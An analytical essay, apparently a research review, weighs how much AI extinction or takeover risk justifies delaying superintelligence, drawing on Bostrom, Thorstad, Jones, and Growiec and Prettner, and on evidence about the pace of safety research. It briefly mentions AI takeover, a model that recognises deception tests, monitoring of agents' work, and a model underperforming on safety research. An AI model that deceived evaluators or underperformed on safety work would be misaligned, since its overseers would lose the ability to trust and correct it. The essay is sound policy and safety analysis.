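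Bostrom's simplifying assumption that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, whatever their age, makes short waits look worse than they are. It would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. At his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the real number is about 62 million, or 0.8% of the population. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most of the deaths come late in that period. Whether another month of waiting is worthwhile depends on how many people would die in that month. With a death rate of 0.8%, the threshold falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The exact wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today rises as they age, but it would still be years.

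### Discounting, better lives and caution

The calculations so far give a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. Bostrom also considers people who care less about later years just because they are later. At a discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years in present terms, less than twice the 18 years that a life expectancy of 40 is worth. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest risk worth taking then drops from 97% to 44%. When people can choose the launch date, the discount rate adds to the denominator of the threshold, which lowers the threshold and makes the best wait longer.

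A better life after the launch has the opposite effect, since every year of delay postpones the improvement. But this effect is limited, because a better future also makes it more important to survive the launch, and waiting makes the launch safer. With 3% discounting and research that removes 10% of the risk each year, people should still wait whenever the risk is above 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good.

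Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less the more years they already have, and who should therefore be willing to wait longer. In his main version, the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, in line with health economics estimates of 0.65 to 0.85. Doubling a life's length then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

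The next table combines these adjustments. Its first column of figures, derived from Bostrom's formulas, gives the highest acceptable risk if people must launch now or never. The waits come from his tables.

| Assumptions | Now-or-never limit | Wait from 20% risk, 10% progress | Wait from 50% risk, 10% progress | Wait from 80% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
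| 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 76 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 72% | No wait | 6.7 years | 27 years |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 32 years |
| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | 94% | No wait | 4.1 years | 3 months |

Bostrom concludes that the adjustments do not overturn the basic result. That conclusion is fair for the middle columns, where the best wait stays between zero and about eleven years, but less fair for dangerous launches with slow safety progress, where it ranges from three months to 76 years.

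A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait. If life after the launch is no better than before, impatient people wait longer, because they care less about the distant centuries they might gain. If life after the launch is twice as good, they also dislike postponing the improvement, so the effect depends on the starting risk and the rate of progress. In that case, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. With a starting risk of 80% and progress of 1% a year, the same change lengthens it from 22 years to 31.

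All these waits would be longer if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that if people expected a 90% fall in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most people could still expect to be alive. In the version with 3% discounting and life twice as good, an immediate fall in the death rate to 1/1,400 would lengthen the wait from 6.7 to 14 years, given a 50% risk and 10% progress.

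One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is, although it could change the answer a great deal. Bostrom agreed that progress there would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but noted that it has been slow so far. He hopes that AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up. But in the paper he doubts that such systems would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

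### Who should want an early launch?

An average remaining life expectancy of 40 years combines people with very different interests. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, using the death rate of someone with ten years left in the formula gives a threshold of 48% and a best wait of about four months. For someone with sixty years left, the threshold is 13% and the best wait is almost 13 years.

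Even this understates the difference. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch. An early launch would not lower their risk of ordinary death until they are older, so if life after the launch is no better than now, any fall in the launch risk is worth the wait for them.

According to Bostrom, poor, sick and unhappy people also have more reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. He argues that prioritarian theories of justice, which give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, would usually make the best launch date earlier. He also points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

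The conclusion depends on how age affects who counts as badly off. If having few years left is a misfortune, old people get extra weight and the date moves earlier. The date moves later if young people get the extra weight instead, because having already lived a long time counts as good fortune. Bostrom rejects this second idea. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less.

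Bostrom also considers the view that a life is complete at about seventy, so that further years add little. The best date would then be much later, since young people could lose a full life while old people would have little to gain. He replies that extra years may seem unattractive today only because old age brings illness and loneliness, which the imagined medicine would remove. He cites a 1998 survey by Tsevat and colleagues, in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is evidence that very old people value their lives even in poor health, but it does not settle whether a society should put young people at risk to extend old people's lives.

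### Children and future generations

People rarely care only about their own remaining years. In the LessWrong discussion, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that an old person may accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but a young person may want an earlier one for the sake of a grandparent, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. He said the wish that the world should not end belongs in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside.

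Leaving that wish out changes the result a lot. Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the discussion, argued that the choice of ethical view almost settles the answer. If only the present generation counts and only AI can let it live for centuries, then of course it should gamble on AI. Earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to stake humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Habryka compared the view to that of a sociopath who doesn't mind killing others to stay alive.

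Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as only one of several ethical theories that share influence over a decision in a "moral parliament", and that it is useful to work out what each theory implies. In a 2003 paper, he had argued from the impersonal view that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. He also claimed that governments act more as if they cared only about their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. For instance, they spend far more on services for the present population than on nuclear waste or climate change.

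Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations, but pointed out that this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people do not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. That finding counts against giving future generations overwhelming weight, but it does not show that people give them none.

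Giving even a small weight to future generations changes the answer. The reader who found the misprint reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations' sake. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Their remaining life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from 19% to about 6%. A five-year wait would lower the risk to 12% and shorten their life expectancy by little more than 2%.

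The gains require so little sacrifice because life expectancy changes little near the best date. In this example, launching on that date adds less than one year to the 1,120 years that people could expect from launching immediately. The formula gives a wait of 8 months, but people have little reason to prefer that to a slightly shorter or longer one. If safety research makes no progress, however, the sacrifice gains only the extra years before the launch.

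### From life expectancy to policy

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose the launch date, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Yet he sums up a possible practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then be prepared to pause briefly before full deployment, when he expects safety research to progress fastest.

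In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström considers this combination irresponsible. He calls the restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as just the result of a calculation. He argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if the promised analysis of future generations might come too late. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery analogy and the slogan in favour of acceleration and forget the assumptions. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

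The surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A surgeon normally needs the patient's permission, whereas a company could launch superintelligence without asking the billions of people it might kill. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree, though not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a complete ban. He suspects, without citing a survey, that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, a planner who launched anyway to maximise life expectancy would override the preferences of most of the people the policy is meant to benefit.

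Kulveit objected that the analysis hands the patient's decision to a social planner. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final choice, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform that choice regardless of who ought to make it. He also expects the processes that determine the outcome to fall short of moral or democratic ideals. This reply defends the calculation as advice but gives no one the authority to act on it. People with a real say could give as much weight as they liked to their grandchildren or to generations not yet born, and might choose a much later date than the one that maximises their own years of life.

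## What is delay worth if future generations and the economy are counted?

Bostrom argued in 2003 that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years if all possible future lives count. Economists who weigh AI's risks against growth reach much less extreme answers, which depend heavily on how much people gain from getting richer.

We can compare these views by how much existential risk their holders would accept to avoid a one-year delay. Someone who would accept 0.1 percentage points would support a one-year pause if it lowered the risk by more than that.

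### Astronomical waste

Bostrom began with the loss from delaying space settlement, which he called astronomical waste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling them. If the settlers were minds simulated on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

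This looks like an overwhelming case for speed, but extinction would cost far more than any realistic delay. Let L be the number of years a successful civilisation would last, and P its chance of success after a delay of d years. The delay costs d years in the cases that go well. If it also raises the chance of success by Δ, it gains L years in those extra cases, so it is worthwhile if

Δ × L > P × d.

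Galaxies last for billions of years. If L is one billion years and P is close to 1, one percentage point of risk is worth ten million years. A single year is therefore worth about a one-in-a-billion (0.0000001%) change in risk.

Bostrom assumes that value adds up across lives, that possible people count as much as actual ones, that future lives would be worth living and that it doesn't matter when they are lived. He says the conclusion still holds if these premises are relaxed somewhat, including with some discounting of later lives. However, it doesn't hold at the discount rates economists normally use. At 3% a year, a one-year delay reduces the value of even an endless future by only about 3%.

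The background hazard, meaning the risk from other dangers during the wait, matters far more than the lost time. If that hazard is 0.1% a year, it is a million times the yearly loss from delay in Bostrom's argument. Someone who accepts his argument should therefore favor another year of waiting only if it lowers the launch risk by at least about 0.1 percentage points, provided that a successful launch would end the other dangers.

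### How long and how good would the future be?

That proviso matters a great deal. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows what happens if the danger never goes away. Let each century be worth v, and let humanity face the same extinction risk r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% in every century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value, because the same risk returns in the next. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth five years, compared with Bostrom's estimate of ten million. If a year's delay counts as a year lost, it must reduce this century's risk by 0.2 percentage points to break even.

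Reducing risk now is worth more if the future keeps improving, but high risk in later centuries still limits the gain. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from today. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and almost 50,000 times if it is 0.2%.

Very large values are defensible only if humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk falls to a very low level. If the risk drops to 0.1% per century after this century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 1,000 years. To reach Bostrom's ten million years, the later risk would have to be one in ten million per century. The dangerous period must also be short. If it lasted twenty centuries with a 20% risk in each, humanity would have only a 1.4% chance of surviving the nineteen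 after this one.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. According to a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, he considers three arguments that it will, including the idea that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, and finds none convincing. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth models, richer people spend more on safety, which is another reason to expect the risk to fall. A reader of the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected that its conclusion depends mostly on assuming constant risk, when 10^20 people should be harder to wipe out than 10^10. That seems right for asteroids and plagues, but less so for hostile AI, which could follow people to other stars.

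Doubting that the future would be good does not necessarily change the exchange rate between delay and extinction risk. If future lives were half as good as Bostrom supposes, extinction and delay would each lose half as much value, so the rate would stay the same. The rate does change if something valuable survives the disaster. In the comments on Katja Grace's LessWrong post *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Matthew Barnett argued that AIs with complex, long-term goals would matter morally even if their goals looked bizarre to humans. An AI takeover might then replace humanity's descendants with other beings of value. If their future were worth 90% as much as a human one, the tolerable risk would be ten times higher, though still only one in 100 million. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that even on Barnett's view, possible futures could differ in value by many orders of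 magnitude.

Another worry is that the argument lets tiny probabilities of vast gains dominate everything else, which philosophers call fanaticism. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* cites a later claim by Bostrom that removing one millionth of one percentage point of existential risk is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives today. By the 2003 reasoning, a 40-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by just over one in 25 million, even though much of today's population would die during the delay. Ignoring any chance smaller than, say, one in a million would avoid this, but it would not affect the case for a pause that lowers the risk from 20% to 18%.

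### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists usually ask how much risk is worth taking for higher living standards. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asks how long people should run an AI that raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% risk of extinction each year it runs. He made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

Let g be the yearly growth, δ the yearly risk and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of running the AI gains g and costs δ × v, so people should continue until

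v = g/δ.

In the US, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6 today. This ratio rises as people get richer, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, people should switch the AI off when v reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and v rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. In that case, people should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

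If γ is 2, the welfare from a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and equals 1 today. A year is then worth 6 now and would stay below 7 however rich people became. With so little left to gain, they should stop after 4.5 years, having taken a 4% risk. If the AI's risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never switch it on under either assumption, because g/δ would be 5, which is less than today's v of 6.

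In a second model, Jones treats the risk as a single event at launch and asks how high a risk is worth taking if the alternative is never to launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people face a 1% yearly risk of death.

| Curvature (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
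| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth hardly raises the tolerable risk, but longer lives raise it a lot. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can directly offset years lost to extinction.

Giving more weight to the future can therefore either lower or raise the tolerable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, a much lower discount rate cuts that risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only wealth, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. The tolerable risk rises in the second case partly because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's life span would justify a risk of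 up to 50%.

Jones notes that it may be better to wait while people make the AI safer, although he does not model this. His welfare formula can still be used to value a one-year delay. If the launch risk is already small, consumption grows by 2% a year until the launch, and γ is 2, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. Infinite consumption would raise the required reduction to only 0.3 points, while halving the death rate would raise it to 0.7. So a reduction of less than one percentage point can justify a year's delay, even for a planner who would accept a 29% risk rather than forgo AI for ever.

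### What Americans already pay for safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a more direct method. US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 a person, more than the average yearly output per person of about $85,000. If the danger comes at some point in the next two decades, removing it could justify spending 5% of national income every year, before accounting for how effective the spending is.

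Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, or about $3,400 a person, when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At the official value of life, removing the whole risk would have been worth $30,000 a person. Jones acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because the sacrifice did not remove the risk and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount.

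If lost output is the only cost of a pause, the same arithmetic gives the reduction in risk needed to break even. A pause that cost Americans as much as the Covid slump would have to lower their risk of death by 0.034 percentage points. One that cost them an entire year's output would have to lower it by 0.85 points. Neither figure includes deaths that AI medicine might have prevented without the pause.

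Jones also calculates how much to spend on safety if AI is coming anyway. In his main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending one full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. Counting an equal number of future people as well raises the share to 29.5%.

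The best share to spend on safety depends heavily on whether the spending works. It averages 8.1% across ten million simulations with different assumptions, but it is zero in a third of them, mostly where the risk is low and safety work is ineffective. The time until the danger arrives matters less. Under the best policy, the remaining risk is 0.78% with five years, 0.67% with ten and 0.62% with twenty. The second decade removes only 0.05 percentage points of risk, or 0.005 a year, partly because people spend less each year when they have more time.

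### A planner who wants near-certainty

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are much more cautious. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to build transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than humans. If AI takes over and is aligned with humanity, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year. If it is misaligned, everyone dies at once. With a discount rate of 3% and a utility curvature of 1.5, the planner accepts an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. They conclude that the planner would avoid the technology in nearly all scenarios unless it was "almost" completely safe.

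The planner also gives heavy weight to later disasters. If extinction were certain to follow the takeover, the planner would build the AI only if extinction came at least 196 years later. If the danger kept growing with consumption forever, the planner would not build it.

But the limit rises from 0.28% to 45% if the curvature is 1. Growiec and Prettner prefer the higher curvature because most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1. They also warn that the few politicians and executives who make the decisions may be much less cautious than the planner.

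Their low limit on tolerable risk also depends on how highly they value life. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6 years. Using his value in their main case, with the same growth, discounting and curvature, raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Their results therefore support great caution only if life is worth far more than US agencies assume.

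For a one-year delay at low risk, the rate is about 0.01 percentage points in the main case and 1.4 with a curvature of 1. Even with a curvature of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

### What risk is a year worth?

Few people state their own rate, but several did in the discussion of Grace's post. Greenblatt put his at about 0.1% existential risk per year of delay. Habryka called this "very aggressive" and guessed that society would endorse a rate closer to 0.01%. He doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner.

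Most of this disagreement came from which harms of delay each included. Greenblatt was imagining a US government that already took the danger seriously, but with about a 1% chance each year that a war, a pandemic or another shock would disrupt it and leave someone worse in control of AI. When he counted only deaths during the delay, his rate was 0.002%, a fifth of Habryka's guess for society. Habryka accepted that the higher figure made sense once it included such shocks.

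Others thought a year was worth much more. Logan Riggs reasoned that about 1% of people die each year, so anyone who cares equally about everyone alive today should want a full percentage point of safety in return for a year's delay. Barnett thought common sense also supported a figure closer to 1% than to 0.1%, since societies spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction. Greenblatt answered that societies spend even less on fighting ageing, and that most people care more about children living full lives than about old people living longer.

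The table shows how far risk would have to fall, under each of these views, to justify a one-year delay. The calculated figures assume that the launch risk is already low. Only Greenblatt's higher rate includes other dangers during the delay.

| View | Percentage points per year of delay |
|---|---|
| All future lives count, for a billion years | 0.0000001 |
| Greenblatt, counting only deaths during the wait | 0.002 |
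| Habryka's guess for society | 0.01 |
| Planner with the 0.28% limit | 0.01 |
| US value of life, pause as costly as the Covid slump | 0.03 |
| Greenblatt, including outside shocks | 0.1 |
| All future lives count, but a 20% risk returns every century | 0.2 |
| AI brings 10% growth, γ = 2 | 0.2 |
| The same, with half the death rate | 0.7 |
| Riggs, counting people alive today | 1 |
| 30% growth, curvature of 1 | 1.4 |
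| Bostrom's basic model for people alive today | 2.4 |

The last figure would be about 0.7 with the actual global death rate of 0.8%. Apart from the first row, the rates still differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but many decisions do not depend on which is right. A year of safety research that lowers the risk from 20% to 18% would meet the requirement in every row but the last. It would justify the wait on that view too, because the basic model requires a reduction of only 1.9 percentage points when the risk is 20%. If a year of research lowered the risk by only 0.05 points, the delay would be worthwhile on most views in the upper half of the table but on none in the lower half.

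Barnett and Greenblatt disagree mainly about how much risk a pause would remove. Barnett puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4% and doubts that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed two-year pause could cut the risk of an AI takeover by around half. If such a pause halved Barnett's 4%, it would reduce the risk by one percentage point per year of delay, which is about the rate Barnett attributes to common sense.

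## Does extra time become extra safety?

Barnett and Greenblatt disagree about safety productivity, the rate at which research lowers later hazard. No one has measured this rate yet, and guesses differ widely. Gan fitted a rate of 8.3% a month to the AI Futures Project's judgments. At that rate, research halves the hazard every eight months. At the 10% a year used in the launch example, halving it takes about six and a half years.

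### What has to happen during the delay

A month of delay lowers the risk only if people work on the problem with enough compute, their work succeeds, the results still apply to later and stronger models, and developers use them.

Hardly anyone worked on developing penicillin in the decade after its discovery. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) recounts that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses.

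A restriction can also block the research that would make waiting worthwhile. Grace mentions that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. A pause on AI that sends all compute to customers would cause a milder version of this problem. In Gan's model, safety research continues at half its usual speed during such a pause, because researchers can still learn from the AI models in use but have no compute of their own.

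In the fullest version of Gan's model, the stock of safety knowledge, S, changes each month by

a × σ(F) × y(s) − d × S × speed.

Here y(s) is the effect of s, the share of compute that goes to safety research. The term σ(F) describes how fruitful such research is with models of capability F, and a is the unknown productivity. The last part is the knowledge that goes out of date as models advance, so it is zero during a pause and grows with the speed of progress afterwards.

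The formula has no term for adoption because it assumes that everything researchers learn protects every model immediately. Real companies may take longer to apply what researchers learn. In a 2022 essay on AI strategy, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez estimated that if OpenAI or DeepMind built human-level AI within a few years, each of the proposed safety measures they considered would have only about a 20% chance of being used. Karpf blames commercial incentives for this kind of neglect and argues that an unregulated race for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes.

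### How research turns time into safety

The value of an extra year depends on how research progresses. We can return to the example of a launch with a 20% risk of disaster, ignoring the background hazard.

The earlier calculations assumed constant proportional gains, meaning each year of research removes the same share of the remaining risk. Under this assumption, the risk keeps falling but never reaches zero. At 10% a year, the first year lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, and the tenth lowers it from 7.7% to 7.0%.

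Extra compute brings diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share that safety research receives:

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/s₀),

where s₀ is the usual share, 5%. This is why 20 times the compute makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast. If 10% is the usual yearly gain, a year with all compute on safety lowers the launch risk to 15.0%. A year in which safety research takes over only the compute of capability research lowers it to 15.9%, and a year in which all compute serves customers lowers it to 19.0%. The same delay can thus be worth five times as much under one rule as under another.

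Under the formula, time is also hard to replace with compute. Doubling the compute for safety research during a one-year delay lowers the risk to 17.6%, while adding a second year with the usual share of compute lowers it to 16.2%. Gan chose the two halves and the square root for illustration, so the exact figures matter little, but the second year still lowers risk more whenever extra compute has clearly diminishing returns.

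Constant gains are a strange assumption for a problem that nobody has solved before. In 2014 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a different model for problems of unknown difficulty. If people cannot say even roughly how much work a problem needs, each doubling of the total effort is about equally likely to solve it. Suppose researchers have worked for five years without success, the problem may need up to 100 years of work at their current pace, and a solution would remove the whole launch risk. The chance that the next year brings the solution is then

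ln(6/5) / ln(100/5) = 6.1%,

which lowers the launch risk from 20% to 18.8%. After 20 years of failure, one more year would lower it only to 19.4%.

The yield in this model depends on how much work a year adds relative to all the work done before. If the field grew fast enough to do as much work next year as in the previous five combined, its chance of success would be 23% and the risk would fall to 15.4%. A young, fast-growing field therefore gains more from an extra year than an old field of constant size.

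Adding people or compute can't speed up work in which each step has to wait for the one before it. The essay *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of such serial research. If it does, and every length in that range is equally likely, a delay of less than 10 years achieves nothing, while a delay of 20 years has an even chance of removing the risk. A one-year delay would be decisive only if the work were almost finished.

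Deadlines of this kind may also come one after another. In *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity points out that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next stage's AI safe. Two spare years at a late stage would not help if preparation for an earlier stage had already failed.

Knowledge can also lose value as models change. A test that catches deception in today's models might fail on a model that can recognise the test. If half of what researchers learn still applies to stronger models, a 10% gain shrinks to 5.1%, and a year of delay lowers the launch risk only to 19.0%. Gan finds a similar loss in the AI scenario, where the risk at full speed is 75%. A twelve-month pause at the start, with compute moved from capability research to safety, cuts that risk by 60 percentage points if all knowledge carries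 over and by 44 if half does.

The table shows the launch risk after delays of different lengths, from a starting risk of 20%. The last row is based on the 20% chance of adoption from Larsen and colleagues and on the assumption that unused research gives no protection.

| How research progresses | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gains of 10% a year | 18.0% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
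| The same, with all compute on safety | 15.0% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Unknown difficulty, after five years of work | 18.8% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| 10 to 30 years of serial research | 20.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Constant gains, half the knowledge survives | 19.0% | 11.8% | 7.0% |
| Constant gains, 20% chance of adoption | 19.6% | 17.4% | 16.5% |

Extra time is a poor way to reduce risk when developers are unlikely to use the research it produces. If they already have ten years of research available, raising the chance that they use it from 20% to 40% lowers the risk to 14.8%, a larger reduction than another ten years of research would bring.

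These losses also compound. If half the knowledge survives and developers have a 20% chance of using it, a year of delay lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, about a tenth of the gain in the original example. That would still justify the year at Habryka's rate of 0.01 points, but not at Riggs's rate of one point.

### Does a delay multiply the whole field's work?

A researcher who wants to reduce the risk can work on alignment directly or try to give others more time to do so. Larsen and colleagues argued in 2022 that more researchers should try to buy time. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were doing this and recommended 40% to 60%. Their examples included explaining the risks to AI companies, demonstrating them in experiments and building tests that might persuade a company to hold back a dangerous model.

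Their main argument is that a one-year delay gives every alignment researcher an extra year. Suppose the field has 300 equally productive people. Each of them does one 300th of the field's work each year, so someone who spends a year buying time instead breaks even by delaying the danger by one 300th of a year, or about 29 hours.

The required delay is even shorter for most researchers if some are much more productive than others. Larsen and colleagues thought the best researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If three of the 300 are each 100 times as productive as the others, an ordinary researcher contributes 1/597 of the total and breaks even with a delay of about 15 hours for each year spent on buying time. The three exceptional researchers should continue working on alignment, since each would need to gain the field about two months per year to break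 even.

The reply is that researchers who try to slow AI down are badly outnumbered. Suppose that 30,000 people work on making AI more capable, roughly what some people in the field guessed at the time. Delaying their work by 1/300 of a year means cancelling a year's work by 100 of them. An ordinary alignment researcher would therefore have to cancel the work of 100 people to break even, or about 50 if the three exceptional researchers are in the field.

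This objection is strongest if the researcher has to win people over one at a time. A law or a limit on compute affects all 30,000 at once, and a convincing safety test can change the plans of a whole company. But a larger industry also has more people whose jobs and investments depend on progress, and they will probably resist. A company has much less reason to resist a cheap safety method, which might save it trouble.

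Buying time also takes people away from the alignment research that the extra time is meant for. Suppose the danger is five years away and all researchers are equally productive. If the share who buy time rises from 20% to 50%, the share doing alignment research falls from 80% to 50%. The remaining alignment researchers then need eight years to do what the larger group would have done in five, so those buying time have to delay the danger by three years to keep the total amount of alignment research the same. If productivity instead varies and the three exceptional researchers stay in alignment, a delay of about one year is enough.

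That calculation counts only the total amount of work. If the bottleneck is serial research, any delay helps, even if fewer people are working during it. Larsen and colleagues mention this possibility as another reason to buy time.

They also assumed that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away and that existing approaches to alignment would probably fail. Persuasion has less time to work if human-level AI arrives sooner, and the extra research matters less if existing approaches are good enough. Larsen thought the strongest objection was that slowing the more careful companies could let a less careful one build the technology.

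### Evidence on the rate of safety progress

Recent data cover the amount of work that goes into safety better than the amount of hazard it removes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These metrics would help outsiders check what happens during a delay, but none of them measures how much protection safety research produces.

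Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The share in Gan's scenario is about 9%. If Gan's formula for diminishing returns applied to Anthropic, moving all its research compute to safety would speed up learning by a factor of about 2.5.

Compute may understate the effort that goes into safety research, however. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A study of how a model behaves can take many people but few chips. The rough guess of 300 alignment researchers to 30,000 people working on capabilities puts the staff share at 1%, but it is several years old and both fields have changed.

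AI is meanwhile doing a growing share of the research. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI completed most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, but AI at least collaborated with people on over 90% of it.

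Anthropic produced these figures by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were. The trend is striking even if the grading is rough. But the figures cover AI research as a whole, so they don't measure whether AI speeds up safety work as much as capabilities work.

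Larsen and colleagues guessed in 2022 that a year of alignment research with AI assistants could be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year without them. How much this would reduce the risk depends on how the AI helps. If it makes every step of the research five times as fast, a year of research achieves as much as five years without AI and lowers the launch risk from 20% to 11.8%. If it only adds parallel work, with the diminishing returns that Gan assumes for compute, learning becomes 1.6 times as fast and the risk falls to 16.9%.

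Human review may also become the bottleneck, because someone has to check the AI's work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work for further inspection each week, and that about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. Automated checks handle the rest, so their quality limits how far anyone can rely on research done by AI.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse on some safety research than on comparable capabilities research. Anyone forecasting safety productivity therefore cannot assume that AI will help both kinds of research equally.

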